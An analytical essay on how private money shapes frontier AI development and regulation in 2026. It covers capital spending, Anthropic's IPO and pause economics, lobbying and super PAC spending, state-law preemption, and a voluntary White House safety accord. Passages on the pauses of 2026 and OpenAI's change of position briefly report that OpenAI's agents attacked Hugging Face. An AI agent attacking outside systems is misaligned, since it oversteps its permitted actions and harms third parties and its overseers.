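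At this rate, the four companies spend more in an average month than the Manhattan Project and the Pentagon's request combined. The request is less than a fortieth of what they plan to spend. The companies' spending is not all for AI, since Amazon also builds warehouses, and most of the data centres will serve ordinary customers. Private contractors also did much of the work on the bomb and on Apollo, but the government was the only customer.

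Until recently the companies could pay for their data centres with money from their operations and have plenty left. *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, a Turkish report on their accounts, finds that they took in $498 billion from operations in the first nine months of 2026 and invested $496.7 billion. A year earlier, they had $144 billion left after investing. Further growth in investment therefore depends increasingly on outside money. The four companies and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the same nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*, which also cites a Bank of America estimate that spending could reach $1,163 billion in 2027.

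AI developers have also raised large sums. Anthropic's revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $4.59 billion in 2025, according to the company's prospectus, as cited in AI Central's *The AI Landscape* (2026). In the third quarter of 2026 alone it was $16.96 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November in the largest offering on record, exceeding the $75 billion raised in June by SpaceX, the rocket company that also develops AI. OpenAI has postponed its listing until 2027. In October it cut the target for its next private fundraising from $30 billion to about $20 billion, according to a Financial Times report cited by AI Central.

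### Withholding money is easier than passing a law

Congress can end a government programme by not funding it. In 2003 it cut off funding for Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon project to search personal data for signs of terrorism, although some of the research continued under secret budgets. One chamber can often block a programme's funding by refusing to approve it.

Congress can stop a privately funded programme only by passing a law, which the president has to sign unless two-thirds of each chamber votes to override a veto. If Congress does nothing, a government programme runs out of money but a private one continues. Opponents of a private programme therefore have to win every vote that its supporters would otherwise have had to win. This seems to be the most important effect of private funding, and it doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

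Private funding also weakens any attempt to limit military AI through the defence budget. Congress could refuse to fund language models for the armed forces, and companies would still improve the models for programmers and banks. More than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, each paid Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026). A later Congress could then buy a finished model that civilian customers had paid to develop. The armed forces would still have to connect it to their own data and weapons and test it, so budget cuts would slow military use.

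### Could a company afford to pause?

Anthropic's accounts give the clearest view of what a pause would cost, because no other leading AI developer of its kind has published a prospectus. The company has committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and $69.8 billion of this is due within 12 months. Anthropic may be able to avoid part of the total. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* counts at least $417 billion in payments that Anthropic has promised since late 2025, or nearly double that including contracts that it can cancel or has only planned.

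Most of these costs are fixed, while customers pay according to how much they use Claude. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports the company's warning that slower growth could leave it short of cash and raise the risk of default. According to Yeni Şafak, more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old. The newspaper also cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that freely downloadable models are only about four months behind. A developer that released nothing new for six months might therefore be charging for models no better than those its customers could get for free.

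Anthropic could still survive a short pause. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. The listing brought in about $79.4 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, and six or seven of the company's suppliers and partners agreed to buy another $26 billion of shares. The total is roughly $237 billion, more than three times the computing bills due in the next year, before counting any revenue.

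A long slowdown would be much harder. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts the commitments slightly higher, at $900.9 billion, with about half due through 2030. That is more than $100 billion a year, while Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter rate is about $68 billion a year. Savings could cover the difference for a while, but the contracts suit a much larger company than Anthropic is now. It could spend three months on extra safety tests, but could not easily agree to stay at its present size, which is closer to what a lasting limit on AI development might require.

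Public investors can't vote out the board for pausing, because the seven founders jointly control 50.1% of the votes on most matters and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors. Lenders and cloud companies can still put pressure on the board by demanding payment under their contracts.

On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" over safety and not to bend to business pressure. He argued that the new money made this easier, which is true for a pause of some months. But thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will not slow down by itself and expects to lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI. The prospectus is a better guide to the company's plans than Amodei's promise, because securities law punishes misleading statements in it. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, said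 in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that the company was asking investors "to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

### When other people's savings depend on the race

A slowdown at one developer would also hurt the companies around it. Google and Amazon each own a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the listing price. Both companies also rent computers to Anthropic and sell its models to their customers. According to Yeni Şafak, the International Monetary Fund has warned that if AI earns less than expected, share prices could fall, debts could become harder to repay and promised revenue could fail to arrive.

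Many people have money in these companies without having chosen to invest in AI, because pension funds and retirement accounts often hold funds that must buy whatever is in a share index. Anthropic could become eligible for the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies on that exchange, after 15 trading days. Savers already carry the risk through the older firms. The big technology companies lost almost $900 billion in market value after their October results, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays the Financial Times. Investors were worried about the cost of AI, and no regulator had caused the fall.

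But regulation can have the same effect. AI shares also fell sharply in early November, and Business Standard's *Anthropic targets $1.4 tn valuation in IPO, eyes $90.4 billion fundraise*, a Bloomberg report, attributes this to expectations that politicians would impose tougher rules on data centres. A politician who proposes a strict limit on AI can now expect opponents to say that it will shrink people's pensions. That loss is real, but it isn't a good argument against every rule. If a whole economy depends on companies that one serious accident could ruin, savers also have an interest in safety tests. A law on synthetic DNA or autonomous weapons would barely affect the value of a data centre.

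### Skills and computers outside government

During the Manhattan Project, the government could order scientists to change direction because it employed or paid nearly all of them. Today it has to ask companies what their models can do, or hire people who could earn far more elsewhere. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September and $6.6 million in revenue per employee, according to thezvi. No government testing agency can match the salaries that revenue allows.

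The difference in computing power is just as large. El Capitan, the supercomputer that the United States built to simulate nuclear weapons, cost about $600 million. Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX's AI business about $3.1 billion a month once all the agreed capacity is running, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. One month's payment to this one supplier would buy about five El Capitans. Regulators need enough computing power to test leading models, though not to train them, and for now they largely depend on access that the companies provide.

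### A $200 million contract and a loss of billions

The Pentagon is too small a customer to get its way with Anthropic just by threatening to stop paying. Its entire $200 million contract equals 0.3% of a year's sales at the late-2026 rate of about $68 billion a year. In the first quarter, when the dispute broke out and revenue was $4.73 billion, the contract equalled about 1% of annualized revenue.

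Yet Anthropic told the court that the government's measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026, at least ten times the value of the contract. That loss would come mainly from other customers. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the dispute could lead customers to delay or drop purchases, or to demand extra protection in their contracts. Hegseth's broader ban on military contractors would also have affected far more than the Pentagon's own spending.

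The loss is hard to see in the company's accounts. Moran (2026) reports in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* that revenue for the first nine months was $33.2 billion, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier. Revenue might have been higher without the dispute, and the courts stopped the broadest measures before they could do their full damage. But the government influences a company like this almost entirely through its power over the rest of the market, rather than through its own purchases. In this dispute it used that power to remove limits on military AI, but Congress could use the same power to impose them.

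### Weapons firms depend on governments

Investors have also put money into companies that make autonomous weapons and the software for them. In 2025 the American drone maker Anduril raised $2.5 billion, the German company Helsing raised €600 million, and Shield AI, whose software flies aircraft without a pilot, raised $240 million. Together they raised about $3.4 billion, or 4% of what Anthropic raised in its listing.

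Private money changes when a weapon gets built. A traditional arms company usually waits for a government contract before it develops anything expensive, but a company with venture capital can design a drone and build the factory before it has a buyer. Anduril said in January 2025 that it would spend about $1 billion of its own money on a plant in Ohio. By the time an autonomous weapon reaches the first of the Pentagon's two reviews, the design may be finished, and investors will be waiting for orders. Officials can still reject the weapon, but they have less chance to influence its design.

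In other respects these firms are easier to control than the makers of chatbots. They can legally sell attack drones to very few customers, almost all of them governments, and they need export licences to sell abroad. If armies stopped buying a type of weapon, the firms would soon have to stop making it. The claim that private money has put AI beyond government control is therefore much less convincing for finished weapons than for general-purpose models.

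### Companies are easier to inspect than secret programmes

The government fully controlled the Manhattan Project, and almost nobody outside the project could check what it was doing. Even Harry Truman, the vice-president, learned its details only after he became president in April 1945. Anthropic had to publish a prospectus of more than 300 pages because it wanted to sell shares, so anyone can now read how much computing power it has ordered and from whom. A state laboratory would have disclosed none of this. The prospectus does not show whether Anthropic's models are safe, however, and OpenAI does not have to publish one until it lists its shares.

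People can also sue companies. Moran mentions a lawsuit in which advocacy groups accuse Anthropic and other developers of knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm. But lawsuits are limited because they mostly provide money after the damage. According to Nolan, the prospectus warns that the whole insurance industry may not have enough capacity to cover a catastrophic accident. If a company could never pay for the worst harm it might cause, the threat of a lawsuit won't make it careful enough. This is a strong argument for licences or compulsory tests before release.

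Governments could also act through the suppliers. Anthropic relies on Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Broadcom for computing, and on chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan. A law requiring cloud companies to report very large training runs would need to cover only a handful of firms. But several of these suppliers now own shares in the developers they would have to monitor, so a government couldn't simply trust them to report those customers. American export rules on advanced chips also leave a gap because, LaC News24 notes, they don't prevent Chinese companies from using such chips remotely.

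### The pauses of 2026

Two private developers have paused some of their training, which is the best evidence that such firms can stop. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

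Investors did not punish Anthropic much for this. Its shares closed 17% above the offer price on their first day, even though American share indexes had fallen to seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). OpenAI did cut its fundraising target a month after its September pause, but technology shares were falling generally, so the cut may be unrelated to the pause.

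The pauses show that stopping for a few weeks is practical, which makes it harder for a developer to claim that a law allowing regulators to order such a pause would destroy its business. They don't show that companies would accept a slowdown of a year or more, because they followed embarrassing incidents, covered only part of each company's work, and let the companies decide when to restart.

### China mixes state and private money

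The Chinese government pays for a larger share of its country's AI industry than the US government does. In 2024 it set up a third national fund for computer chips, with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). But private money matters in China too. Alibaba promised in February 2025 to spend at least 380 billion yuan over three years on cloud computing and AI, and a hedge fund financed DeepSeek, one of the best-known Chinese developers.

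Private ownership has not stopped the Chinese government from regulating technology companies. In November 2020, officials halted the payments company Ant Group's stock market listing two days before trading was due to start, although it would have raised more than $34 billion. Since 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment before offering many kinds of chatbot to the Chinese public. Evidently, a government with broad legal powers that is willing to upset investors can control companies it doesn't fund. The United States differs from China here more in its law and politics than in who provides the money. American companies have stronger legal protections, and few people would want American officials to copy Beijing's methods.

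China's chatbot rules apply to services for the public and do not restrict the army. State funding doesn't guarantee restraint either, since a government that pays for military AI will cut its budget only if it wants less of it. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would therefore need two kinds of enforcement. The United States would have to pass laws that bind its companies, while China would also have to limit programmes that its government finances and can keep secret.

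## Do technology firms block regulation or ask for it?

A legislature can restrain a privately funded race only by passing laws, so the firms funding the race have good reason to influence those laws. Much of the industry has spent heavily to stop states from regulating AI, while OpenAI now asks for compulsory national rules and Anthropic helps fund efforts to elect politicians who want strict ones. Firms mostly support rules that cost them little, with some exceptions, but a rule can be good even if it suits the firms that support it.

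### Lobbying in Washington

US law requires companies to report each quarter how much they spend on lobbying the federal government and which subjects they raise. Eight large technology firms spent $71 million in 2025, according to *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories* by Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics. Of that, Meta spent $26.3 million and OpenAI almost $3 million. Anthropic, which was not among the eight, spent $3.1 million, more than four times its 2024 total, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top*. Sludge (2026) reports a total of over $105 million for 11 firms.

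Spending rose again in 2026. Issue One's *Big Tech Spends Millions to Buy Influence in Washington* counts $41 million for 11 firms and their trade associations in the first half of the year, 8% more than a year earlier. For the third quarter, POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* gives a combined total of about $7.5 million for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) notes that the companies' own filings add up to only $5.79 million and attributes the gap to different accounting methods. The lower figure is safer to use, and it is tiny for these companies. Anthropic's share, $2.11 million, was about $1 for every $8,000 of its revenue that quarter.

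Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) notes that lobbying filings do not show which side a company took, and that spending alone can't prove that lobbying changed a decision. Anthropic lobbied on chip export controls, which it supports and Nvidia has fought. OpenAI lobbied on antitrust protection for competitors that share information, which companies might need if they ever agreed to slow down together.

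Lobbyists also benefit from knowing the technology. Academics quoted by Sludge said that AI lobbyists present their visits to congressional offices as education, which gives them an edge over public-interest groups. Congress closed its own source of technical advice, the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1995.

### Rival election funds

Technology donors have spent much more on elections, largely through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on campaigns but may not give money to candidates. One super PAC, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 and wants light federal regulation in place of state laws. It has one affiliate for Democrats, another for Republicans, and a non-profit arm that can run issue advertisements without naming its donors, according to HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026).

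Public First supports candidates who want more oversight. Gold (2025) reports in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* that two former members of Congress, a Democrat and a Republican, founded it. Meta has a separate committee, partly to counter regulation by the states.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main donors | OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic, which gave half of the $80 million raised by its main arm |
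| Spending on the 2026 elections | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called | 10 of 17 |
| New York primary in June | $8 million against Alex Bores | $15 million for him |

The information on donors comes from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, and the other figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a Bloomberg report. These figures contradict a campaigner who told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". That side does have more very rich donors, though. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, reports that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million during the election cycle and Brockman and his wife $50 million, mainly to Republicans. Some of that money may have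 served other interests, such as cryptocurrency.

Bores, the state legislator behind New York's RAISE Act, lost his primary for a seat in Congress. His defeat was a warning to other politicians, but it doesn't prove that the $8 million spent against him decided the race, since his supporters spent almost twice as much. The defeat also hurt the side that spent against him, because OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million.

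Leading the Future backed 41 winners, but many of its candidates were in safe seats. In competitive races, AI and cryptocurrency committees spent most of their money backing losers, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026). The AI committees' largest expenditure of the general election supported a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). By then both networks had largely withdrawn from contested races, which *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) attributes to a backlash in both parties.

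Donors may help elect a candidate who then opposes the policies they want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then publicly supported state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, and their view probably matters more to a politician than one donor's opinion.

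### The campaign to override state laws

Federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws, would let companies follow one set of rules. In the first serious attempt, the industry's allies attached a ten-year ban on state AI laws to a budget bill. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. An attempt to add preemption to the annual defence bill also failed that December. By March 2026 Republican leaders were planning a third attempt as part of a package on children's online safety, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*.

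On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also excluded states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund. A president can sue a state and try to withhold money, but cannot repeal its laws, as Alan Butler of the privacy group EPIC has argued throughout (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Issue One is therefore wrong to describe the order as a moratorium on AI regulation.

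The order has achieved little. Several of its main steps had stalled by May, according to The National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that would treat laws like Colorado's as overridden where they conflict with federal rules, but EPIC replied that the commission has no such power.

In March the White House also told Congress that a new law should stop states from regulating AI development or penalising developers when someone else breaks the law with their product, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). If a terrorist used a chatbot to help make a biological weapon, the limit on penalties could protect the chatbot's developer from state action even if the developer had been careless.

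Obernolte and Trahan's June compromise draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years in exchange for audits and fines, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Trahan has since rewritten the draft to spare stronger state laws.

As of early December 2026, no federal statute overrides the states' AI laws, and the industry's chances of getting one have fallen. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, with 56 of the 100 Senate seats. They can therefore block a broad override. But Republicans can block strict federal rules, because most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster and Trump can veto what passes. If both are blocked, the state laws will remain.

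Trade groups have also fought those laws one at a time. In May, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a panel on 1 December where CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, said that some states require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they need for the check. His complaint about conflicting duties is reasonable, but it is a better argument for national rules on everyday services than on catastrophic risk, where California and New York impose similar duties on only a few very large developers.

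CCIA also estimates that preemption would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035. Most of that would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes.

### OpenAI's changes of position

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested to the Senate that the government should license powerful AI models. Two years later he told senators that requiring official approval before release would be "disastrous".

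The company's position on California also changed. In August 2024 it opposed SB 1047, which would have banned the release of unreasonably dangerous models, and said such rules should be national. In March 2025 it asked the Trump administration for relief from state regulation in return for voluntary cooperation. In August 2025 it urged California to accept compliance with federal or European standards in place of separate state duties. It then welcomed SB 53 after the governor signed it. The reversal was only partial, because SB 53, unlike SB 1047, lets the developer decide whether to release a model.

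In September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements and backed the independent evaluators in the FRONTIER Act, according to The Straits Times. A few weeks earlier, the company had published its findings on how its own agents attacked Hugging Face. The incident may have changed the minds of OpenAI's executives, or they may have expected new rules and wanted to help write them. Either way, supporting the evaluators is a real concession, because the evaluators would report directly to the government.

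### The White House accord

On 29 September the government accepted promises instead of rules. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and Brockman for OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. The one-page text, as The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes it, asks each company for four layers of control:

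1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour, including biological and chemical threats, and prevent it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks these controls and sees that problems are fixed.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports.

Microsoft's chief executive and two executives from Palantir, which makes software for armed forces, attended the meeting but did not sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The accord's list of dangers does not include autonomous weapons.

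Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the companies have no other obligation to follow it. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Congress did not pass it, and it sets no penalty. It provides no government auditor or common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company can choose its own evaluator and standard. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers. That might cover a plainly false claim to have an outside auditor, but a promise of "robust" controls is too vague to qualify.

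Suppose a signatory's tests showed that a new model gave beginners substantial help with a known biological weapon. The internal team, the evaluator and the board committee should all hear about it, and the company should fix the problem. If the board released the model anyway, nobody could use the accord to stop the release or fine the company.

The accord says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. Amodei's reading is better for the public, because outside audits without a common standard could reassure people more than they should. But a company that has already hired an auditor will find it harder to argue that it can't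 comply with a law requiring one.

### What firms accept and what they resist

| Rule | Who would bear most of the cost | What AI firms have done |
|---|---|---|
| Screening of DNA orders | DNA suppliers | The heads of major AI companies signed a letter in favour |
| Published safety plans and incident reports | Large developers, many of which already publish plans | Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, and OpenAI welcomed it after it passed |
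| Independent evaluators | The largest developers | OpenAI and Anthropic support them |
| Limits on release | Developers, through delays and lost sales | OpenAI opposed SB 1047, and Anthropic asked for changes |
| Liability for harm that users cause | Developers | Meta objected to it in SB 1047, especially for open models |

Cost explains most of this pattern. A safety plan costs a large developer little more than staff time. A blocked release could cost far more. Anthropic, for example, depends on its newest models for most of its revenue. Liability is harder to budget for because the damages from one disaster might exceed everything a company owns. Firms also make the fair objection that they can't control everything a customer does. That objection is weaker when a company foresaw the misuse from its own tests and did nothing.

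Cost does not fully explain Anthropic's position. Its draft federal bill would let officials halt AI models, including Anthropic's own. The company may sincerely think the danger justifies this. It also has a practical motive, because the government suspended its models in June without such a law, and the bill would put any decision to halt a model before a judge.

A firm's public position can also differ from its executives' spending. OpenAI expressed support for the RAISE Act after New York's governor had weakened it, but money from OpenAI's president then helped defeat the man who wrote the act.

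### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means that a regulator or a law comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it can keep competitors out. Sacks applied this argument to Anthropic in October 2025, accusing it of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

If audits and reports cost every developer $10 million a year, Anthropic would spend about 0.015% of its sales on them. A start-up with revenue of $50 million would spend 20% and might give up. The large company could therefore gain from the rule even if the rule made nobody safer.

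Lawmakers can limit this effect by sparing small firms. For a firm at SB 53's revenue threshold of $500 million, the same $10 million would be 2% of sales, so capture is a weak objection to SB 53. The objection would be stronger against a law that required every university laboratory to buy a licence, or that let the largest companies write the tests their rivals must pass. The accord comes close to letting them do so, because its signatories are to meet and set industry standards.

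Supporters of regulation reply that a rule can serve both a firm and the public. For example, a binding rule on DNA screening would stop less careful suppliers from undercutting careful ones, and it would make dangerous orders harder to place. Mehta and Hopkins want codified rules but still warn of regulatory capture there. A company's motives are a reason to check a bill's details, but the bill should be judged by whether it reduces the danger and whether a competent newcomer could comply.

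Companies can also capture policy by keeping rules weak. For example, a federal law that replaced the state laws with a requirement to publish a safety plan would suit the largest developers very well, even though it would not make it harder for start-ups to enter the market.

### People who work for both sides

In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in its Reserve, to advise it part-time on technology. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research chief who was advising Thinking Machines. Three days later the Pentagon announced its contract with OpenAI worth up to $200 million. No public evidence connects the two events, and the Army said the officers would stay out of projects that could benefit their companies. But even if they never discuss a particular contract,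 their advice on what the Army should want from AI may help the whole industry.

Sacks, a technology investor, has had more direct power over policy. Issue One says the December 2025 order gave him a part in organising the task force against state laws. It also says that he had sold some large holdings, but that he and his firm still controlled more than 400 investments in AI-related companies. This is a documented conflict of interest, but it does not prove that he supported preemption for the money, since many people without such investments also support it.

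Officials also leave government to work for AI companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the Commerce Department's AI testing institute, later joined Anthropic. Officials who hope for such a job may be reluctant to anger a future employer. But a strict ban on hiring from industry, or on leaving for it, would worsen the government's shortage of experts, because most people who can test a leading model have worked for a company that makes one.

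Better pay would help. The June draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have given the testing institute's successor $300 million over three years, or $100 million a year. Anthropic takes in $100 million in about 13 hours. Governments can also make officials sell their shares, keep them out of decisions about former employers, and make them wait before lobbying old colleagues. These measures cost little, though a long waiting period would put off some good candidates.

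### Influence that someone can document

The best-documented case concerns SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. In July 2024 Anthropic wrote to the state's legislators asking them to drop penalties for unsafe practices that had not yet caused harm. In August they narrowed the state's power to impose those penalties, and Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, said the amendments addressed Anthropic's main concerns. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The public record shows the company most associated with regulation weakening a bill before supporting it.

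The evidence on the EU's AI Act is nearly as good. Documents that TIME obtained in 2023 show that OpenAI had asked European officials not to treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default, and later drafts moved closer to that position. Other companies wanted the same thing, so nobody can say how much OpenAI's request influenced the drafts.

Most other claims of company influence rely on evidence about money and timing. In December 2025, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China after months of lobbying by the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Lau and colleagues describe Huang's close relationship with the president, so he probably influenced the decision, but Trump may also have wanted the sales for his own reasons. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over the original. The lawsuits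 probably added pressure, although the governor had doubted the law since he signed it in 2024.

Issue One goes further and treats Trump's order against state laws as something that lobbying bought. Its spending figures are reliable, but they don't show that lobbying led to the order. Influence can also be missed. If a legislator drops a bill for fear of an $8 million campaign like the one against Bores, there will be no vote or amendment to record it.
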